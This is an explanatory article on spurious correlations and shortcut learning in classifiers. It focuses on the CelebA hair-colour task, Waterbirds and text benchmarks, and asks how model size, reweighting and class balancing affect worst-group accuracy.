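# Spurious correlations and overparameterisation: why neural networks exploit attribute shortcuts and how dataset balancing addresses them

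## Spurious attributes, groups and worst-group error

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between the label a model has to predict and a property of the input that does not define that label. Suppose a developer trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to tell from a photograph whether a person is blond, and nearly all the blond people in the training photographs are women. The classifier can get most of those photographs right by relying partly on signs of gender. It may then label a blond man "not blond".

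The example comes from CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity faces in which fewer than 1% of training photographs show a blond man. The correlation between hair colour and gender is real within CelebA, but it is called spurious because it is unstable. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that such correlations tend to change when real-world data shift. Another collection might contain as many blond men as blond women, and "blond" would still mean the same thing.

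### Labels, attributes and groups

Researchers write $y$ for the label, here blond or not blond, and $a$ for the spurious attribute, here gender, which CelebA records as male or female. A spurious attribute correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A group is all the examples that share one label and one attribute value, written $g = (y, a)$ in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). Two labels and two genders make four groups, including blond men.

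The classifier receives only the photograph, so it can use gender only through visible cues such as jaw shape or make-up. The core feature is the part of the input that defines the label, which here is the hair. Core and spurious features can be hard to separate. *DDB* (2025) points out that most blond people in CelebA are women with long hair. Hair length therefore correlates with the blond label too, and a classifier that relies on hair might be using its length rather than its colour.

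In the simplest case, the majority groups are common and follow the correlation, while the minority groups are rare and break it. In CelebA, blond women and non-blond men follow the correlation, and blond men and non-blond women break it. CelebA fits this scheme only in part, because non-blond women are not rare in it.

### Shortcut learning

The blond man is one example of a large class of failures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many of them under the name "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a network that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach.

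In their toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke the link between position and shape. It had learned to use position, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended cue.

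Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they work. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, while the intended rule still works after that change. A hair-colour classifier that relies on gender will therefore appear accurate on new photographs from CelebA, because they contain the same correlation between gender and hair colour.

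Other communities know the same problem by other names, such as the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers mostly cite work from within their own community. More data does not solve the problem by itself. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) argued that large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts, and *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines the general-purpose datasets used for today's vision models for such shortcuts.

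### Average error and worst-group error

Write $\mathrm{Err}_g(f)$ for the error of a model $f$ on group $g$, meaning the fraction of that group's examples that it labels wrongly. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data, then the average error over all examples is

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{avg}}(f) = \sum_g p_g \,\mathrm{Err}_g(f),$$

and the worst-group error is

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_g \,\mathrm{Err}_g(f).$$

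Worst-group accuracy is one minus worst-group error. The second formula does not include the shares $p_g$, so a group of twenty people counts as much as a group of five hundred.

Here is how far apart the two can be. The figures are invented, for a test set of 1,000 photographs.

| Group | Photographs | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Blond women | 400 | 392 | 98% |
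| Non-blond women | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Blond men | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The classifier is 95% accurate on average but misclassifies most blond men. A rule that ignored hair and labelled every woman blond and every man not blond would be 90% accurate on these photographs, with 0% accuracy on both minority groups, blond men and non-blond women.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to do better. Its name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

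$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th photograph, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Training uses a loss because a raw count of mistakes changes in jumps and is hard to minimise step by step. The formula does not include the attribute $a$. If the training set has the same proportions as the table, blond men supply 2% of the terms in the sum. Correcting all twelve mistakes on blond men would raise average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, as much as correcting twelve of the eighteen mistakes on the two majority groups.

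### Why the worst group matters

Worst-group error matters partly because the group may consist of people who have a claim to equal treatment. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. More recently, in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested a range of vision models on photographs of 1,981 consenting people and found, among other things, lower performance for older people. An average over everyone would have missed this gap, though the gap alone does not establish a spurious correlation, since a model can do badly on a group for other reasons.

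The other reason is that the group proportions can change after deployment. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumption, called subpopulation shift, in which the distribution within each group stays the same but the shares $p_g$ change. If we apply the classifier in the table to data in which all four groups are equally common, its accuracy on each group stays the same, but its average accuracy drops from 95% to about 78%.

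More generally, if the shares move from $p_g$ to $q_g$, average error changes by $\sum_g (q_g - p_g)\,\mathrm{Err}_g(f)$. The change is large only if the shares move a lot and the group errors differ a lot, and its sign depends on the direction of the move. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) works this out formally. A shift towards the easy groups would make the classifier look better. But no change in the shares can push average error above the worst-group error, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use this fact to justify the measure, since the worst-group loss is the highest average loss that any mixture of the groups could produce. In the table, the maximum error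 is 60%. This limit applies only to mixtures of the defined groups, and it is not guaranteed if the blond men in the new collection look different from those in the old one.

Worst-group accuracy also has drawbacks. It measures only one group, so a classifier with 60% accuracy on all four groups would score higher than the one in the table, though hardly anyone would want it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models on twelve datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important metrics. The measure is also noisy when the group is small. With twenty blond men, an observed accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that having too few minority examples in the validation data, the held-out examples that developers use to choose between models, made that choice unreliable.

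### Fitting every training example

Training error is the fraction of training examples that the finished model gets wrong. Test error is the same fraction on examples not used in training, such as the new photographs discussed so far. A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to bring training error to zero.

Zero training error does not show whether a network has found a usable pattern or has memorised, that is, fitted each example through its own noise in a way that does not carry over to new examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so that there was no relation between images and labels to learn. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still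 reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, which is chance. With the true labels and otherwise the same settings, it reached 100% in training and 85.75% on the test. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) adds that separately trained networks which have memorised the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on unseen ones.

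A network can reach zero training error by using hair to classify the few blond men in its training set, in which case it should recognise new blond men too. It can also reach zero training error by relying on gender for most photographs and memorising the blond men as exceptions, using some incidental detail of each picture.

Real networks can behave much like the invented classifier. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used ordinary ERM to train a ResNet50, a widely used image network, to classify hair colour in CelebA. Its average test accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group fell from 99.9% in training to 41.1% on the test set.

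Making a model larger can reduce its test error even after it fits every training example. The textbook view is that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, falling while the model is too simple for the data and rising as it starts to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, tested models beyond this range. Using a simple model of adjustable size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, they found that test error peaked at about 10,000 parameters, just where the model first fitted every example, then fell below the lowest error any smaller model had reached. Their explanation for this pattern, called double descent, is that a model barely large enough to fit the data is forced into an irregular fit, whereas a much larger one can fit the same data in many ways, and the training procedures they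 studied favour smooth fits with small coefficients. When they fitted a curve to ten points, the coefficients had a scaled overall size of about 695 with 40 parameters and about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve was visibly smoother.

The peak does not always appear. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that it is generally absent when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, perhaps because common training practices such as early stopping smooth it away. It also occurs outside neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it in a linear model and traces reports of it back to 1989. Still, making a model larger than it needs to be to fit its training data often lowers its average test error.

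In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues trained models with extra weight on rare groups in the loss. They found that enlarging a model beyond the size needed for zero training error lowered its average test error but raised its worst-group test error. Under plain ERM, worst-group error was poor at every size. When they discarded most of the majority data to make all groups the same size, instead of reweighting, larger models did better on the worst group as well.

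## The CelebA hair-colour task

The 2020 finding about model size comes from experiments on two sets of photographs, the larger of which is CelebA. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* to train networks that find and describe faces in pictures. It holds 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities. A "professional labeling company" gave every picture forty yes-or-no labels, including Eyeglasses, Pointy Nose and Attractive. The hair-colour task uses only two of them, Blond_Hair and Male, a pairing that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made popular in 2019.

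CelebA's official training, validation and test sets are split by person. Liu and colleagues put roughly eight thousand celebrities in the training set and a thousand in each of the others, so a network should gain nothing on the test set from remembering a face. However, this separation depends on correct identity labels, and some are wrong. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that CelebA lists Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones, two different women, as one person. It also reports that spelling variants split some people into several identities, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

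These are the group counts, which *ExMap* (2024) gives for all three parts:

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.85% | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 100% | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Non-blond women are the largest group in CelebA, even though they break the correlation between gender and hair colour. *Just Train Twice* (2021) still calls them a minority group, but notes that blond men are far fewer. *HSFM* (2026) uses a modified version of the dataset with 5,000 training pictures each of blond women and non-blond men, and 100 each of the other two groups. This version is a much harsher test because gender alone gives the right answer for 98% of its training pictures, far more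 than in the original.

### What gender is worth as evidence

In the training set 24.2% of the women are blond and 2.0% of the men. To see what a classifier can gain from this, write $h$ for what the hair in a picture looks like and $a$ for the person's gender. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the person is blond:

$$\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid h,a)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid h,a)}=\frac{P(h\mid \text{blond},a)}{P(h\mid \text{not blond},a)}\times\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid a)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid a)}.$$

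The fraction with $h$ on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures the evidence from the hair. It is how many times more common such hair is among blond people of that gender than among non-blond people of the same gender. The last fraction is the prior odds, which depend only on gender. They are 22,880 to 71,629 (about 0.32) for a woman and 1,387 to 66,874 (about 0.021) for a man.

A model with the best possible average accuracy on this data predicts "blond" whenever the product exceeds one. Hair like that in the picture must therefore be more than 3.1 times as common among blond people as among others if the person is a woman, and more than 48 times as common if the person is a man. The ratio between these thresholds is the table's odds ratio, 15.4. If a picture shows sandy hair that is twenty times as common among blond people as among others, the best prediction is "blond" for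 a woman and "not blond" for a man.

Such a model makes the best use of its data, and it would do so without memorising any pictures. But its bias affects the prediction only when the hair colour is ambiguous. Platinum hair in good light might have a likelihood ratio in the thousands, in which case gender would not change the prediction. A network that misses most blond men, as the ordinary ResNet50 in the previous section did, is either identifying hair colour poorly or relying on gender more than the data justify.

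Part of the men's threshold is unrelated to gender. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) separates two sources of bias in CelebA: non-blond people outnumber blond people 5.7 to 1, and blond men are a rare group. If hair colour and gender were unrelated, the threshold would be 5.7 for everyone. The correlation multiplies it by 8.4 for men, giving 48, and lowers it to 3.1 for women. Balancing the two hair-colour classes would remove the factor of 5.7 without requiring gender labels.

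Gender cannot substitute for hair in the CelebA task. Blond people are a minority among both women and men, so a classifier given only gender would do best to answer "not blond" every time. It would be right on 85.1% of the training pictures, the same as the best classifier with no input. Classifying every woman as blond and every man as not blond would be right on only 55%.

### Waterbirds and two text datasets

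In Waterbirds, the other set of photographs in the 2020 experiments, the background is nearly enough to predict the class. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues assembled the set from two older collections. They took bird photographs labelled with each bird's species and exact outline, and classed seabirds and waterfowl as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background and 5% have the other one.

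This gave 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that ignored the bird and read the background would be right 95% of the time, against 77% for always answering "landbird". (Anyone who looks up these counts in Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, should know that their table swaps the names of the two classes and of the two backgrounds, so that the 56 appear there as landbirds on water.)

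In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, unlike the training set, each class appears equally often on land and on water, so the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues could balance these sets because they chose the backgrounds themselves, but they could not create more CelebA photographs of blond men in the same way. They weighted the group accuracies by each group's share of the training set to keep the average accuracy comparable with the training data.

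Researchers often use two text datasets alongside these. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence, because 76% of pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of other pairs.

CivilComments consists of online forum comments that the model has to classify as toxic or non-toxic. In its coarse version, the attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or black. Of the comments that mention at least one, 16% are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest.

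The counts in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' table are enough to work out how much each attribute reveals:

| Training set | Examples | Smallest group | Always the commonest label | Best guess from the attribute alone | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 76.8% | 95.0% | 359 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 15 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 33.4% | 38.1% | 7 (contradiction against the rest) |
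| CivilComments, coarse | 269,038 | 12,731 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 2.3 |

One remedy is unlikely to work equally well on all these datasets. Papers on this subject nevertheless tend to average their results over the datasets or report them side by side, as if each posed the same problem at a different level of difficulty.

### How good the hair labels are

Hair colour is a matter of degree, but the Blond_Hair label has only two values, so every person must be labelled blond or not blond, even when a hat covers their hair. Liu and colleagues did not describe how the labelling company decided such cases, so later auditors had to infer this from the labels.

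Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, asked two people to label the same 1,000 pictures independently. The two disagreed about blond hair in 101 pictures, Male in 23, eyeglasses in 3 and high cheekbones in 512, which is no better than chance. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of pictures in CelebA that show the same photograph twice, perhaps with a change of brightness. The original Blond_Hair labels contradict each other in 112 of those pairs, or 2%. About 7% of the blond labels in the 5,068 pairs belong to a picture whose duplicate has the opposite label.

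Other checks give a similar impression. For *MAAD-Face* (2020), three people reviewed 100 CelebA pictures per attribute and agreed with 94% of the Blond_Hair labels, though the paper offers its figures only as indicators. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of all the pictures have one or more wrong labels. With forty labels per picture, an error rate of 1% per label would be enough to produce that figure, so it does not imply that many hair labels are wrong. Doubtful labels are, however, more concentrated in some sets of pictures. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), a vision-language model's output contradicted the labels of 1,679 out of 3,839 pictures that the paper's method had singled out, many of which looked ambiguous.

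A labelling error rate of a few per cent would do little harm to a large group, but blond men are a small group, and mislabelled pictures from two much larger groups end up in it. If the labellers wrongly marked 1% of the non-blond men as blond, they would add some 670 pictures to the blond men, about half the size of that group.

Errors in the gender labels have the same effect. Wu and colleagues checked 500 pictures labelled male and judged 4.2% of those labels wrong. At that rate, about 2,900 of the 68,261 pictures labelled male in the training set would show women. If those women were blond as often as other women are, about 700 of the 1,387 "blond men" would be women.

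That figure is probably too high. *MAAD-Face* reports no mistakes in the 50 male labels its reviewers checked, and the Male labels disagree in only 12 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs. Random errors at a rate of 4.2% would have produced well over a hundred disagreements, though the labellers may have made the same mistake on both copies. Checking the 180 test pictures by hand would settle the question for the most important group and take an afternoon.

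The two kinds of mistake distort the score in opposite directions. A dark-haired man mislabelled as blond lowers the score of a classifier that reads his hair correctly. A blond woman mislabelled as male raises the score of a classifier that relies on gender, because it easily gets her hair colour right. Label noise is also relevant to model size, since a network that fits every training example has to memorise the mislabelled ones and a smaller network does not have to. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues mention unequal label noise as one way real groups can differ, but they exclude it from their synthetic data.

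### What the Male label stands for

Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, point out that the Male label records how somebody classified a face from its appearance, and that there is little documentation of who classified the faces or how they resolved unclear cases. The label does not record biological sex or the person's own account of their gender. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, add that it forces people's presentation into two categories.

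Labelling perceived gender is arguably appropriate for this task, because a network can use only appearance. But the label then stands for many visible features. Park and He found a correlation of −0.79 between Male and Wearing Lipstick, and −0.67 between Male and Heavy Makeup, so a network described as using gender may be using lipstick.

Blond hair is correlated with other attributes as well. According to *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024), 46% of the blond people in CelebA have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others, and hardly any blond people are bald or wear a hat, while more than 8% of the others do. Blond men may therefore be hard to classify for reasons that have little to do with the jaw or make-up, such as short hair, which leaves less hair visible.

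Serianni and colleagues looked for such a hidden factor by training networks on subsets of CelebA in which the correlation between hair and Male ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. They measured the overlap between the image regions the networks used for the hair label and those they used for Male. The overlap shrank as the correlation weakened for wavy hair, but did not change for blond hair. They suspect an unlabelled confounder, a third property tied to both blond hair and Male, and warn that its influence might be hard to remove by rebalancing the groups.

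This evidence is only suggestive. The measure compares locations in the image and ignores colour and shape, so two networks could use the same part of the hair for different reasons. The correlation in the subsets also did not reach zero. In practice, rebalancing does improve accuracy on blond men, even if it does not fully remove the shortcut.

### 180 blond men

Worst-group accuracy on CelebA usually means accuracy on the 180 blond men in the test set, so each man classified correctly adds 0.56 percentage points. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues reported 41.1% for ordinary training, which is 74 of the 180 men classified correctly.

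If a classifier has a true accuracy $p$ on such pictures, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.85$ and $n = 180$ this is 2.7 percentage points, so a reported 85% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80% to 90%. The difference between two methods that both score around 85% would have a standard error of 3.8 points if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice the standard error is usually smaller, because both methods are tested on the same pictures and tend to misclassify the same ones.

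The formula also assumes that the 180 pictures are independent, but CelebA has about twenty pictures per celebrity, so some of the 180 may show the same man. If they showed sixty men three times each, and a classifier always got all three pictures of a man right or all three wrong, the standard error would rise from 2.7 to 4.6 points.

Published error bars generally leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few blond men. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ran every setting five times, more than earlier work had, and reported the spread. Their error bars cover the shuffling of the data, the choice of subsample and the random starting values of the last layer. But all five runs were tested on the same 180 blond men, so the spread does not measure how much the results would change with a different 180. The validation set, which developers use to pick the best of many candidate models,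 has only 182 blond men.

### Consent and celebrity

The people pictured in CelebA did not volunteer for it. MMLAB, the laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that released the dataset, restricts the pictures to non-commercial research in the terms of use in *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. The laboratory states there that it took the pictures from the Internet and does not own them, and it mentions no permission from the people they show. Being famous does not mean a person has agreed to be labelled Chubby or Big Nose, and *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* describes many of the dataset's categories as subjective, harmful or both.

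Celebrities are also an unrepresentative sample. Park and He argue that their photographs follow media conventions that associate femininity with youth and ornament, and masculinity with maturity and authority. When they grouped CelebA's labels by how often they occur together, make-up fell into one cluster with Young, and beards, neckties and signs of ageing into another with Male. Gender is probably easier to detect in these pictures than in ordinary snapshots, which would make a model more likely to use it as a shortcut. The error rate for blond men in CelebA is therefore a poor guide to how well a product would perform on blond men in the general public.

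The obvious replacement for CelebA would be a dataset of consenting people like the one Xiang and colleagues used. That dataset covers only about a fifth as many people, so a rare group within it would be very small.

### Why researchers keep using it

Delzer and Bender still used the task in their 2026 comparison, but they warned that its labels are inconsistent and partly inaccurate. They called gender arguably the most complex spurious feature they tested, while some of the others were as simple as a watermark.

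CelebA's complexity is a good reason to keep using it. Its correlation occurs naturally in the photographs, is partial, and involves many visible cues at once, as correlations outside the laboratory generally do. Waterbirds offers more control but less realism. *SpurLens* (2025) notes that models never trained on Waterbirds may fail on it merely because the pasted pictures look strange. CelebA also has enough blond men in its training set for experiments that discard most of the other pictures, whereas the same experiments on Waterbirds leave 56 birds per group.

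The other reason to use CelebA is that a new method can be compared with years of earlier work. The flaws in the test pictures are at least the same for every method, and they matter less when the difference between scores is large. A jump from 41% to 85% accuracy on blond men is more than ten standard errors, which is too large to be explained by any plausible amount of mislabelling or bad luck with 180 pictures. A two-point lead over a rival method is only about four pictures, so mislabelling or chance could explain it.

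## Whether larger models do worse on the smallest group

### The 2020 measurements

To measure the effect of size, Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of model at different sizes. For CelebA they used a ResNet10, a shallower relative of the ResNet50 that missed most blond men, and varied its width, which sets how many features each layer computes, from 1 to 96. They trained each network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), without the random flips and crops that developers often use to vary the pictures. Worst-group error fluctuated between epochs, so they reported the average over the last ten.

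The Waterbirds experiment used a simpler model. A ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, converted each picture into a fixed list of numbers. Multiplying that list by a random matrix and replacing negative results with zero gave $m$ new numbers, called random features. Only a logistic regression, a linear classifier that took these features as input, was then trained, so $m$ was the size of the model. The experiment varied $m$ from 1 to 10,000.

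Both experiments used reweighting, which divides each example's loss by $\hat p_{g_i}$, the share of the training set that belongs to its group, before averaging:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The four groups then count equally. In CelebA, each blond man has 52 times the weight of a non-blond woman, and in Waterbirds, each waterbird on land has 62 times the weight of a landbird on land.

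| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks with zero training error | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, best model with zero training error | 0% | 42.4% |

On both datasets, the model with the lowest worst-group test error was too small to fit its training data. The wide CelebA networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified more than 108 of the 180 in the test set. Average test error, however, fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen one of the largest models.

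The difference on CelebA is more than 34 percentage points, or about seven standard errors for a group of 180, so chance in the choice of test pictures cannot explain it. But the experiment covers only one small architecture on CelebA and a linear classifier on Waterbirds, with weak regularisation or none. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights and stops the models from fitting every example, made the large reweighted models much better on the worst group.

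### The same models without reweighting

In an appendix, Sagawa and colleagues repeated both experiments with plain ERM. Worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every width and about 44% on Waterbirds. Average error still fell with size, to a low of 4.6% at width 96 on CelebA and 4.2% at 6,000 features on Waterbirds.

Reweighting greatly reduced worst-group error in small models, but large models lost almost all of this benefit. On Waterbirds, the best reweighted model with zero training error had a worst-group error of 42.4%, barely better than the 44% of models trained without reweighting.

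People often report that larger networks do worse on minorities without mentioning this condition. It is easy to miss in the paper's abstract, which opens with the general claim and mentions upweighting only towards the end. Even a specialist paper, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), wrongly describes the 2020 models as ResNet-18 architectures trained with "class-imbalanced ERM". The harm from size appeared in reweighted models, and the CelebA network was a ResNet10.

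Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, describe the result correctly and study the ERM case, which they call "less understood". Their regression model predicts a number from two sets of inputs, one core and one spurious. To measure how much the model relies on the spurious inputs, they replace the core inputs with unrelated ones, such as a truck in place of a boat on the same blue background. If the prediction still varies with the original label, the model is using the background.

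Ordinary linear regression, with more examples than inputs, does not rely on the spurious part on average. That changes once a penalty on large coefficients is added. Take one core and one spurious variable, each with variance 1, and let the correlation between them be $\alpha$. The label equals the core variable plus noise, so the correct coefficients are 1 and 0. With a penalty of strength $\tau$ and unlimited data, the fitted coefficients are

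$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1+\tau-\alpha^2}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{\alpha\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the core and spurious coefficients are 0.48 and 0.31. The penalty shrinks the core coefficient, and the correlated spurious variable partly compensates for this.

Bombari and Mondelli then prove that a very large random-features model behaves like linear regression with such a penalty, even if nobody adds one. The strength of the equivalent penalty is

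$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{p}\,\frac{\lambda}{\mu_1^2},$$

where $2d$ is the number of inputs, $n$ the number of examples, $p$ the number of parameters and $\lambda$ whatever penalty the developer did add. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the activation function, the fixed curve that the model applies to each feature.

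With $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains, and it does not contain $p$. Once a model of this kind is far larger than its dataset, making it larger should not change how much it relies on the spurious part. This fits the flat ERM results of 2020. The theorem applies to squared loss and to models whose features are random rather than learned, so it plausibly explains the Waterbirds experiment but is a looser analogy for a ResNet trained on faces. Reliance also depends on the activation function, and in the simulations it was clear with a common S-shaped function and close to zero with a nearly linear one.

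### Larger networks under ordinary training

Reweighting by group requires group labels, which many developers do not have. Pham, Chan and colleagues therefore tested the effect of model size under ERM alone, across a much wider range of networks, in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021). They first reran the 2020 designs without reweighting. On CelebA, worst-group error fell slightly with width and levelled off near 50%, and on Waterbirds it stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 features.

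They then tested networks that people use in practice. For images, these were ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, and MobileNets, which are small enough for phones. For MultiNLI, they used BERT, a language model, with 2 to 12 layers. They trained the ResNets and BERT both from random starting weights and from pretrained weights, which had already been trained on a large general dataset. They trained every model to convergence, with training accuracy at or near 100%.

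Larger models did no worse in any of these series. Among pretrained models, size sometimes helped. Going from a ResNet18 to a ResNet152 reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%, and larger BERT models did better on MultiNLI. Size neither helped nor hurt models trained from scratch. On CelebA hair colour, it made no clear difference with or without pretraining.

To check that these trends did not depend on one set of test pictures, Pham and colleagues also shuffled examples between the training, validation and test sets, keeping the group proportions, and trained again. Few studies of this task do that. (On CelebA it presumably also put pictures of the same celebrity on both sides of the split, which the official division avoids.)

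These results agree with the 2020 paper, in which ERM models also did badly at every size. In addition, larger pretrained networks did better than smaller ones. A pretrained ResNet152 has more parameters than a pretrained ResNet18, but it has also learned better features from ImageNet. The features are a more likely cause of the gain than size, since the gain disappeared when the same architectures started from random weights.

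Pham and colleagues advise developers who lack group labels to use larger pretrained models. Their data support this for Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On CelebA, the advice is harmless but achieves little, since their ERM baseline still misclassified over 40% of the worst group.

### Fine-tuning with balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues studied class balancing, which requires no group labels. They took pretrained models and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on the new task, using six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 (a more recent image network) and five of BERT, from 3.4 million to about 100 million parameters. They did not use early stopping, which halts training when validation results stop improving, because they wanted to see the full effect of overfitting. On CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual.

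With suitable balancing, larger models generally did better on the worst group. Gains reached 12 percentage points among models that fitted every training example and 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with a method unsuited to the dataset, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew, and it fell most on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in every case.

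On the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy on the worst group kept rising well after models became large enough to fit every training example, though it should have dropped if fitting every example were harmful in itself. On CivilComments it dropped slightly after that point, and LaBonte and colleagues could not explain the difference. On MultiNLI, larger BERT models were much more accurate on the worst group, but BERT did not reach zero training error at any size.

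They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, balancing made the trend with size much more favourable, whether they retrained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, it raised accuracy at all sizes but did not change the trend, so scale helped ConvNeXt-V2 but not ResNets on this hair-colour task.

The conclusion depends on using a suitable balancing method, which differed by dataset. On CelebA, discarding data from the larger class worked best. On Waterbirds, that method did harm, and a mixture of discarding and resampling worked best. With the wrong method, using a larger model may have no effect or make things worse.

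### Which disagreements are real

| Experiment | Objective | Starting point | End of training | Zero training error | Effect of size on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, reweighted | All groups count equally | Random weights (CelebA), fixed pretrained features (Waterbirds) | 50 epochs (CelebA), convergence (Waterbirds) | Larger models only | Harmful |
| Sagawa and colleagues, ERM | All examples count equally | As above | As above | Larger models only | Poor at every size |
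| Pham and colleagues | All examples count equally | Random or pretrained weights | Convergence | Reached or nearly reached | Harmless, sometimes helpful if pretrained |
| LaBonte and colleagues, balanced | Classes count equally | Pretrained weights | 20 or 100 epochs, no early stopping | Larger models, but never on MultiNLI | Mostly helpful |
| LaBonte and colleagues, unbalanced | All examples count equally | Pretrained weights | As above | As above | Flat or harmful |

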